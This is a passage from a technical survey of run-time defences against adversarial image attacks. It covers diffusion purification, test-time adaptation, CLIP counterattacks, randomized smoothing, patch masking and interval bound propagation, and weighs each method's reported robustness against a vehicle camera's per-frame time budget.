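1. It adds random noise, giving √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise, where ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise and removes a little of it, again and again, until none is left.
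3. The classifier runs on the result.

With ᾱ = 0.9, for example, a perturbation of 0.06 per pixel shrinks to 0.057, and the added noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.32, masks it. The diffusion model then fills in detail using what it learned about natural images, ideally without the perturbation. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture's content.

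Diffusion purification needs no backward passes, but it runs a large network at least once per step. *NADD* (2026), a diffusion purifier, takes 1.2 seconds for ten steps and 24.7 seconds for 200 on an ImageNet photograph. That is about 0.12 seconds per step, so even one step would take longer than three frames of the 30-frame-per-second camera.

### Adapting the model

Adaptive defences change the network's parameters or its activations, the values each layer passes to the next, rather than the image. Closed-loop control first learns a simplified description of normal activations from training images. For each new input, it uses gradient descent to choose offsets that bring the activations closer to that description, which takes five forward and four backward passes. SODEF, another adaptive defence, adds a layer that solves a differential equation designed so that slightly different starting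 points settle to the same result.

Tent, a method for coping with unfamiliar data, updates a network's parameters as inputs arrive to make its predictions more confident, but attacked inputs can mislead it. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adds a protective layer called SAFER. When the attack didn't target SAFER, Tent alone scored 4.98% under PGD and 2.69% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, while Tent with SAFER scored about 73% under both. When the attack targeted the combined system, it did only slightly better than plain Tent.

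### Nine defences re-tested in 2022

SAFER's drop follows a pattern that Croce and colleagues documented in 2022. They designed an attack for each of nine published defences. Their attacker knew the defence and all its parameters but could not predict its random draws. The table below gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255. The last column gives the same network's robust accuracy without the defence.

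| Defence | What it changes | Running time | Published | Re-measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | Input | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | Input | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | Input | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | Input | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | Model | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
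| ADP | Input | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purifier | Input | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | Input | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the defences ran on networks that were already robust from training. None of the five improved its network, and four made it slightly worse. The remaining four defences ran on networks with little or no robustness and added some, but only ADP added much. Its 33.7% is well below the 63.0% that an adversarially trained network in the same study reached with a single forward pass.

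The camera has 30 ms per frame to run both a 10 ms detector and its defence, so the two together can take at most three times as long as the detector alone. Only SODEF is fast enough, and it lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

The anti-adversary defence takes two gradient steps that make the network more confident in its first answer. These steps normally cannot change that answer, but they do change the gradient that an attacker would follow. Croce and colleagues therefore used an attack that relies only on the predicted label, and got 66.6% both with and without the defence.

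Their study has limits. To fit the contrastive purifier on one graphics processor, they cut its batch from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened it. For closed-loop control, they had to train their own network and search for undocumented settings, and reached only 34.5% when they repeated the original test. Neither problem seems large enough to make the published figures credible.

### Why iteration and randomness inflate the scores

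A gradient attack uses the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input pixel. If the defence is iterative, the attacker has to calculate that derivative through every correction step. Some steps have no useful derivative, and over many steps the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. The attack then stops making progress, and the defence looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist.

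Attackers get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the whole defence forwards, then compute the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues got the 3.7% against SOAP by also averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images, which pushed every stage of the cleaning towards a wrong answer.

Randomness causes attackers a different problem, because a change that defeats the defence on one run may fail on the next. The gradient from a single run is noisy, so attackers average it over many runs. Against ADP, the attack took ten steps, with 200 runs at each. Randomness increases the computation an attack needs, but it may add little robustness. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random draws of the contrastive purifier, its score fell from 58.4% to 56.4%.

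Some inflated scores come from the testing software. Testers often prepare adversarial examples against the undefended network and then use them to test the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. If the undefended network is robust, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on images prepared this way, and 52.2% on images that an attack had pushed as far as it could towards a wrong answer.

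### The low-entropy-prior method

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* presents REAL, a successor to SOAP. It builds on the observation that networks are often very confident in their wrong answers to adversarial examples. High confidence means low entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over the predicted probabilities p. Entropy is about 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.10 for three equal ones. REAL first adjusts the image to raise the entropy, which undoes the false confidence, and then to lower it, so that the network can become confident in a new answer. SOAP's consistency score guides both stages.

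Each of the two stages takes three gradient steps, and REAL repeats both stages up to five times, for at most 30 steps. On CIFAR-10, REAL takes 3.03 seconds per image at batch size one, on unnamed hardware, compared with 0.69 seconds for SOAP. REAL skips images that already look clean and stops early when the scores are good enough, so an attacker could slow it down with images that need all five rounds.

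Across seven attacks that did not target the defence, REAL's lowest score on CIFAR-10 with a small network was 58.29%, against 51.02% for SOAP. REAL's designers then ran the attack that had broken SOAP, and REAL's score fell to 18.70%, still well above the 4.00% that the same network scored without purification. With a larger network, REAL scored 20.50%, only 3.3 points more than the 17.20% the network scored alone. SOAP scored 11.30% with the larger network, which is worse than no purification.

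The same designers also combined REAL with ADP and reported at least 92.13% accuracy under every attack they tried. But they measured at least 72.99% for ADP alone, whereas Croce and colleagues had found 33.7% on the same type of network. The designers' attacks were evidently too weak to show how the combination would do against an attacker who knew about it.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

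Diffusion purifiers are especially hard to test because they are both iterative and random. Under the adaptive attack in its original paper, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.88%. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against these defences. *ADBM* (2024) also judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, and used exact gradients averaged over enough runs that adding more no longer helped.

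The most damaging evaluation of diffusion purification is *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). Purification is meant to work because its output should look like a natural image, whatever the input. Kassis and colleagues point out that the diffusion model is itself a neural network with errors that an attacker can exploit. They prove that an attack which follows the gradient back through the whole process steers the diffusion model into producing images the classifier gets wrong.

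They also found faults in the code behind earlier attacks. Rounding could make the backward calculation use different time steps from the forward one. Some defences steer the cleaning by comparing the result with the original input, and the earlier code left out this effect of the input on the output. Earlier attacks also processed runs one at a time and so averaged over only a few, whereas the corrected code processes up to 128 in parallel on CIFAR-10.

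They also object to judging each adversarial example by a single purification. Suppose 20% of the random purifications of an image lead to a wrong answer. A single test would then count the image as robust 80% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. Under a test with repeated purifications, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

This criterion is stricter than the usual one, and whether it is fair depends on the system. A login page can block someone after a few attempts, while a spam filter may let a sender try indefinitely. A car's camera gives an attacker repeated attempts automatically, because an altered road sign stays in view and the defence purifies a new image of it 30 times a second. The stricter figure applies if one wrong frame can trigger braking, but it is too pessimistic if the car acts only on answers that persist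 over many frames.

Kassis and colleagues suggest classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote. This restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks, but each vote requires another purification. They also report that smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels reduced the robustness of majority voting to about 0%. These changes are a different class of attack from the norm-bounded perturbations behind the other figures here. Diffusion denoising can also certify robustness, but only within small L2 radii and with thousands of noisy samples per input.

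### Purification in one step

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) reduces the delay with OSCP, a method that replaces the repeated denoising with a single step. Distillation trains a network to produce in one step the result that a diffusion model would reach in many. The training adds adversarial perturbations as well as random noise, so the network learns to remove both. In use, OSCP compresses the image, adds noise, denoises it once and expands it again. An edge map of the incoming image guides the denoising so that shapes stay in place.

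On a graphics processor that the paper lists as an NVIDIA F40, OSCP takes about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image, while DiffPure takes about 11 seconds. OSCP takes about 0.5 seconds per face image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

OSCP's headline score is 74.19% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with the widely used classifier ResNet-50. Lei and colleagues also tested an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, at the larger radius of 8/255. Under that attack, OSCP scored 59.0% with ResNet-50 and 34.1% with another classifier, ViT-B/16, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure. The larger radius probably explains little of the drop from 74.19%, since OSCP still scored 74.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a sample of 1,000 images.

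Even 59.0% may be too high, because the attack ran for only ten steps and did not average over random runs. Lei and colleagues considered averaging unnecessary because their distilled network is deterministic. However, the procedure adds random noise before that network runs, and they fixed the random seed in every experiment. A deployed system would need the kind of repeated testing that *DiffBreak* introduced if it drew fresh noise, and would be predictable if it reused the same noise.

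Other fast purifiers are in a similar range. *DBLP* (2025) also uses distillation and takes 0.2 seconds per image. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) puts a lightweight smoothing filter in front of the diffusion model, and reports that this stage neutralises many adversarial examples in under a second. All three papers present their speeds as suitable for real-time use, but 0.1 seconds is five times the 20 ms that the camera has to spare.

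Cutting steps can also reduce robustness. *VideoPure* (2025) compares purifiers for video on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a high-end consumer card. DiffPure took 37.8 seconds and had an average defence score of 70.6%, while a faster version took 3.0 seconds but scored only 49.8%. VideoPure took 8.5 seconds and scored 82.3%, so a better design can recover the lost robustness, but it is still far too slow for live video.

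### Compression and filters for small devices

Purifiers that avoid diffusion can meet the camera's deadline. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies attacks on compression-based defences, includes a defence called CRDR. It uses a neural network to compress and reconstruct the picture, which tends to discard the perturbation. CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 images and the classifier took another 0.5 seconds, or 20 ms per image in total. A diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim took more than an hour for the same 100 images on an RTX 3090. These are throughput figures, so the latency of a single frame could be higher.

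Under a ten-step attack at 4/255, CRDR was 35.88% accurate and Lee and Kim's purifier was 42.15% accurate. The better of two adversarially trained networks in the comparison was 33.20% accurate, with no extra computation per image. CRDR was less than three percentage points more accurate than that network but took four times as long to run. In a separate small test at 8/255, the diffusion purifier was only about 20% accurate.

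*DRIFT* (2025) is aimed at devices with little memory and computing power, such as phones. It uses filtered versions of the image instead of a generative model, and takes 0.4 ms per ImageNet picture and 0.03 GB of memory. In the same comparison, DiffPure took between 5.52 and 17.07 seconds and about 7 GB of graphics memory, which rules out most phones. DRIFT's time was probably also measured on a graphics processor, so a phone would be slower, but it could take 50 times as long and still fit into the camera's spare 20 ms. The paper describes DRIFT's robustness as adaptive, but this claim deserves some caution until another team has attacked the defence, because several of the nine defences in the 2022 study had also passed adaptive attacks by their own designers.

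### Training-free defences for CLIP

Since 2025, much of the work on run-time defences has concerned CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies a picture by picking the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of compute and can harm its accuracy on unfamiliar categories, so a defence that needs no training is attractive. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes these training-free methods from those that update parameters at run time.

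*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced the first, test-time counterattack (TTC). It searches for a change δ of up to 4/255 that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it was:

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ 4/255 of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖,

where f is the image encoder and the distance between embeddings is the L2 norm. The search needs no label. Its aim is to push an attacked image out of the region where the attacker put it. According to *FPT-Noise* (2025), a later defence of the same type, the usual setting for attacks at 4/255 is five gradient steps. In practice, nobody knows the attacker's radius in advance, which is why *ReACT-CLIP* chooses the strength of the correction separately for each image.

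*Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, by Brahma and Biswas, describes a defence that avoids the gradient search. It adds random noise to the image at two strengths and measures how much more the embedding moves at the higher one. If the relative change exceeds a threshold, the defence treats the image as adversarial and corrects its embedding using the average embedding of several noisy copies. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer card, this takes 102 ms per image, compared with 100 ms for TTC and 40 ms for AOM, a simpler noise-based method. All three take longer than the 33 ms between frames, though Brahma and Biswas call these times suitable for practical use.

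Under attack at 4/255, undefended CLIP averages 0.10% accuracy over 15 datasets, TTC 21.45% and the new method 48.73%. Accuracy on clean images falls from 64.42% to 60.92%. However, these methods are usually tested against an attacker who has CLIP's parameters but knows nothing of the defence. *FPT-Noise* states this assumption, and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls it the standard setting in the field.

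Even under that assumption, scores vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10, the anti-adversary method scores 78.5% in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) and 0.32% in the comparison by Brahma and Biswas. The two papers started from different versions of CLIP, with 93.4% and 85.12% accuracy on clean images, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a gap this large still makes any single score hard to rely on.

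*ATAC* (2025) is an exception because it tests both its own defence and TTC against attacks designed with full knowledge of each. One attack on TTC searches for images whose embedding hardly moves under the counterattack, so the defence has nothing to correct. At 4/255, both defences lost most of their robustness, but ATAC kept significantly more than TTC, and attacks on it took much longer to run.

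### Making attacks expensive

Croce and colleagues suggested that extra computation by the defender could be justified if it forced the attacker to do even more. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) designed a purifier with this in mind in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*. They train it to move an attacked image past the clean original and further from a wrong answer. One such step raised the robust accuracy of an existing purifier from 47.37% to 56.34% under the BPDA attack. They then combine their purifier with two diffusion processes, partly to make the gradient require more computation.

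This helps most when the attacker has to work quickly or needs a new perturbation for every input. An attacker altering a road sign can spend days computing one perturbation and use it for months, while the car has to run the purifier on every frame.

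## What does a guarantee cost when it needs many runs of the model?

An attacker with enough computing time may still defeat any of the purifiers in the previous section. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds however long the attacker works. It also adds noise, but it runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image and counts how often it predicts each class. The guarantee is based on these counts, and useful counts can take thousands of forward passes.

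### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method starts from any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often across all possible noise draws. If f gives that answer with probability p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

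R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It equals 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

Changing the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof considers all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p on the original cloud. The shift lowers this probability most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than R. In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst.

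The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, so the formula is exact for it. The original image has a total of 0.2 and lies at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.2, so p = Φ(1) = 0.84, and the formula gives a radius of 0.1.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size. More noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy, even though f is trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. At radius 3, their best choice was σ = 1, which certified 12% of images and gave 44% accuracy on unaltered ones.

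*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) points out that the guarantee is much weaker in L-infinity. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square-root conversion used for Counter-Attack turns an L2 radius of 0.5 into an L-infinity radius of 0.33/255, less than one step of brightness. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) offers a version that accounts for computer rounding.

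### Predicting is cheaper than certifying

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use two procedures, each with an allowed error rate α, usually 0.001.

- Predicting takes n votes and returns the winner if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be luck. Otherwise it abstains.
- Certifying uses a small batch of votes to guess the winner, then a fresh and much larger batch to compute a lower bound on p, and puts that bound into the formula. The second batch has to be fresh because a class picked for doing well in one batch will tend to look better in that batch than it really is.

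On an RTX 2080 Ti, predicting one ImageNet image with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, and certifying one with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An operator could certify a test set in advance and only run prediction while the system is in use. Each frame then gets the smoothed classifier's answer, and the test set shows how often such answers are robust, but no individual frame gets a certified radius. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by moving the image to a point where two classes get nearly equal votes.

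### How many votes a radius needs

The best case for certifying is that all n votes agree. The lower bound on p is then 0.001^(1/n), because if p were any smaller, n unanimous votes would have a probability below 0.001. The table gives the resulting radius, and the time if the passes run one after another.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Radius | Time at 2 ms a pass | Time at 10 ms a pass |
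|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.02 s | 0.1 s |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 2 s | 10 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 20 s | 100 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 200 s | 1,000 s |

Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 100,000 takes a thousand times as much computation but makes the certified radius only 2.5 times as large. With fewer than ten votes, the bound is below 1/2, so there is no certificate.

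The camera's 30 ms per frame leave time for three votes at 10 ms a pass, too few to certify any radius. At 2 ms a pass, there is time for 15. If one vote is used to select the class and the other 14 are all for that class, the certified radius is 0.28σ, or 0.07 for σ = 0.25, far below the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Prediction alone, without a certified radius, needs at least 11 unanimous votes, so it would just about fit in the time available.

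Processing the noisy copies in batches saves time, especially with small images. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.15 ms per vote. If that rate held for small batches, 30 ms would allow 200 votes, which could certify a radius of up to 1.8σ.

For video at 30 frames a second, an error rate (α) of 0.001 per frame allows an average of one invalid certificate every 33 seconds. The model's answer may still be right when its certificate is invalid, but an operator who wanted no more than one invalid certificate an hour would need about 1.7 times as many unanimous votes for the same radius.

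### Stopping early

Some inputs need far fewer votes than others. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) take 1,000 votes to get a rough range for p. They then look up the smallest number of votes that should keep the radius within 0.05 of what 100,000 votes would give. Inputs with p near 1/2 get few further votes, because their radius is small anyway.

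With σ = 1, this cut the time for 500 ImageNet images from 962 to 250 minutes, which is still 30 seconds per image. Giving every image the same reduced number of votes took equally long, and some images lost up to 0.35 of their radius. The guarantee is only approximate because the standard bound assumes a sample size fixed beforehand, whereas here the first 1,000 votes helped to set the size and were also included in the final count. Drawing fresh votes for the final count would fix this with little extra computation.

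A system often only needs to know whether an input is robust at one preset radius. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test this in stages, trying to certify with a small sample and moving on to a larger one only if that fails. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of up to 55, and the overall guarantee still holds because each stage gets an equal share of the allowed error. They use part of the saved computation to run 3 to 10 networks together as the base classifier, which raises the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single network.

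*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the stages with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each vote, which *all* contain p with probability at least 1 − α. The program can therefore check the result after every vote and stop at any point.

One way to build such a sequence is with an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value of p, the program bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true value. The expected profit in a fair game is zero, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000 is at most 0.001. The program rules out a candidate when its bets against that candidate have multiplied the stake by 1,000.

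On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 votes and 0.05 seconds to determine whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, while the staged tests needed 1,976 votes and 0.13 seconds. At radius 2, it needed 2,130 votes, compared with 4,623 for the staged tests. Its guarantee is as strong as the original one. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies similar sequences to a network's numerical scores instead of its votes.

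Of all these methods, confidence sequences suit a deadline best, because the bound is valid whenever time runs out. The system can certify the frame if the bound is good enough by then and use its fallback if it isn't. Being able to stop at any time requires a few more votes. With σ = 1, certifying radius 0.5 takes 19 unanimous votes if the number is fixed in advance and 25 with the betting method. An attacker can still use up all the available time with images whose p is close to the threshold.

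### Reusing or predicting the votes

Engineers often compress a network after certifying it. Compression changes the votes, so the old certificates no longer apply directly. Shubham Ugare and colleagues reuse them in incremental randomized smoothing. Kumari and colleagues list this method among the few attempts to reduce the computation needed for inference. If the new network's predictions differ from the old one's on at most 1% of noisy copies, p falls by at most 0.01. A lower bound of 0.99 on p then becomes 0.98, and the radius shrinks from 2.33σ to 2.05σ. When the predictions rarely differ, measuring how often they do takes fewer votes than estimating p again. But the method only helps when certifying the same inputs again, so it doesn't help with the new images a camera keeps producing.

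Training a second network, called a surrogate, to predict how the votes would split saves more time. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) report certification nearly 600 times faster than with 100,000 votes on CIFAR-10, after 180 to 190 hours of sampling to create the training data. But the surrogate can overestimate p, which may make the stated radius too large, so the radius is an estimate, not a guarantee.

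*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrects the surrogate's predictions. It compares them with real votes on a set of calibration images and finds an offset large enough to cover the surrogate's overestimates on all but a chosen share of the images. It then subtracts that offset from every new prediction before computing the radius. One pass replaces 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling. On CIFAR-10 it was 70.26%, against 70.88% with sampling. The computation saved makes up for the preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, which is under an hour of video.

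Their main comparison allows a 25% error rate for both sampling and the surrogate, so it shows little about performance at 0.1%. The surrogate also has a more basic problem, which Counter-Attack's corrected distances share. Its offset is valid for inputs that resemble the calibration images, but an attacker can look for other inputs on which the surrogate badly overestimates p. Sampling doesn't have this problem because its error rate holds for every input, including those an attacker designs.

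In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) account for the attacker when calibrating their method, ProxC. ProxC adds noise to the image once and approves the answer if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to a false approval, so they raise the threshold until ProxC approves few of them.

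The target is for at most 5% of inputs to be both approved and given a changed answer, whatever the attacker does within radius r. An attacker can raise the chance of approval, so the rate on clean images has to be lower, at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, that is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%, so the basic method certifies nothing at r = 0.75.

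On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing had 56.08% certified accuracy with 2,000 passes, and ProxC had 48.53% with 51. Fifty of those passes choose the answer and one approves it. The best Lipschitz-bounded network in the same comparison reached 41.2% with a single pass and a guarantee for each input. At radius 0.5, the gap between ordinary smoothing and ProxC is larger, with 47.62% for smoothing and 28.04% for ProxC. ProxC can send the inputs it rejects to the full certificate, which recovers the lost coverage but needs 829 passes on average. A simpler variant takes both the answer and the approval from one noisy copy, and is the only version that would be fast enough for the camera at 10 ms a pass.

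ProxC's guarantee is an average over inputs, so the error rate for some classes can exceed 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets. As with the diffusion purifiers, an attacker who alters a road sign gets a new attempt with every frame, so a 2% chance of false approval per frame becomes about 45% within a second.

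*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The formula treats the network as linear around the image and calculates how the noise would spread through it. The paper also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values sum to 3, compared with 29.2% for sampling with the same type of noise. Estimating the same votes faster should not nearly triple the number of certified images. The formula may be overstating p, because real networks are not linear across the whole range of the noise, so the paper's claim that the method is statistically sound needs checking against direct sampling.

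### Denoising before the vote

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, which then needs no retraining on noisy images. The denoiser and classifier together form f, and since the theorem assumes nothing about f, the full guarantee still holds. This guarantee is the main difference from the diffusion purifiers in the previous section, which clean the image in a similar way but do not count votes.

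Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a diffusion model followed by a large vision transformer on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was 51.60% at radius 0.5 and 48.19% at radius 0.75, compared with 47.62% and 41.12% for a ResNet-50 trained on noise. Part of the gain may come from using 10,000 votes instead of 2,000. Each vote includes a pass through the diffusion model, so 10,000 votes would take 20 minutes at 0.12 seconds per denoising step, the speed of the purifier *NADD*. ProxC's 51 passes would take about 6 seconds at the same speed, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 34.04%.

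Other recent work tries to get a larger radius from each vote by adjusting the noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses different amounts of noise for different pixels and reports a relative improvement of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second network to choose the noise level for each image.

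Choosing the noise level σ separately for each image can void the certificate, because the proof compares an image with its neighbours under the same noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out how much σ may vary. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, no neighbour can be certified if its σ is more than 4.7% lower than the image's. For ImageNet, the limit is 0.6%. A method that varies σ therefore has to prove that σ hardly changes within the certified radius.

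### Masking instead of noise

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a sticker, where the attacker can change the pixels in any way. A change this strong exceeds any L2 radius that smoothing can certify, but the attacker controls only one part of the image. Defences can therefore cover parts of the image instead of adding noise. Voráček points out that when there are only a few possible random changes, a program can try them all, so the guarantee no longer depends on chance.

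PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, works this way with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks, typically 36, chosen so that at least one of them covers the patch completely wherever it is. It then masks the image in up to two rounds:

1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the new answers match the minority answer, it returns that one. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

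The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the classifier still labels it correctly in the first round when a mask covers the patch, and does so whichever second mask is added. A wrong minority answer fails the second round because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right answer. The defence therefore returns the right answer whether that answer was in the majority or the minority in the first round.

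Checking the condition takes 666 passes and needs the clean image and its correct label, so engineers do it on a test set. As with smoothed prediction, the individual frames that a deployed system processes are not certified. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, Xiang and colleagues reported 62.1% certified robust accuracy and 83.9% accuracy on clean images.

PatchCleanser's first round takes 72 ms at 2 ms a pass, so even an ordinary frame misses the camera's deadline. Using nine masks would cut this to 18 ms, but each mask would have to be larger. For a 32-pixel-wide patch on a 224-pixel-wide picture, the masks would grow from 64 to 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the picture instead of 8%. The second round runs mostly when there is a patch and adds a full set of passes for every minority answer it tests, so the defence is slowest under attack.

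PatchCURE, which Xiang and other colleagues published in 2024, reduces the computation by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once, and only the second runs repeatedly, with masks covering parts of the first part's output. Each value in that output must depend on only a small area of the picture, or the patch would affect all of them. This restriction lowers the network's accuracy. Engineers choose where to split the network: an early split gives accuracy close to PatchCleanser's, while a late one gives a speed close to that of an undefended network. For the faster versions, Xiang and colleagues reported clean and certified accuracy 16 to 23 percentage points above earlier defences of similar speed.

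Suppose the camera's 10 ms detector were a classifier that spent 9.5 ms in its first part and 0.5 ms in its second. With 36 masks, the first round would take 27.5 ms and meet the deadline. Each minority answer would add another 18 ms, so even one would make the frame late unless the hardware could process several masks at once.

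## Can verification software certify inputs as they arrive?

Smoothing and masking need many forward passes because they don't use the network's weights. Formal verification uses the weights to calculate whether any change within the radius could alter the answer. Its certificate has no error rate and needs no added noise. The calculation can take from milliseconds to days, depending on the method, the network and its training.

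Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case by either proving that the input is robust or finding an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier, like the lower-bounding methods that Counter-Attack could use, calculates a bound and returns "unknown" if the bound is too loose to prove anything. Exact checking is NP-complete, so a complete verifier can run for a very long time, and it must also return "unknown" if it hasn't finished by a deadline. A verifier's usefulness for the camera depends on how many frames it can settle in the 20 ms available, since the rest go to the fallback.

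### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of the incomplete methods. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, whatever the attacker does within the radius.

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output is 0.25 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and a positive output means "stop sign". When both pixels are 0.5, both neurons are at 0 and the output is 0.25. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

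1. In the linear layer, the centre of each interval is the neuron's value for the unaltered image, here 0. The half-width is the sum of the pixels' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. That gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so both neurons lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends. Both intervals become 0 to 0.2.
3. The output is lowest when both neurons are at 0.2, which gives 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15.

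The lower bound is negative, so the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because the two neurons cannot both reach 0.2 at the same time. The first reaches it only when x₂ is 0.6 and the second only when x₂ is 0.4, but IBP does not account for their shared inputs. In deep networks this error builds up from layer to layer.

For a radius ε, the lower bound is 0.25 − 4ε, so IBP certifies this image only for radii below 0.0625. But the check is fast, taking about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, because each layer multiplies the centres by its weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of those weights.

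### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

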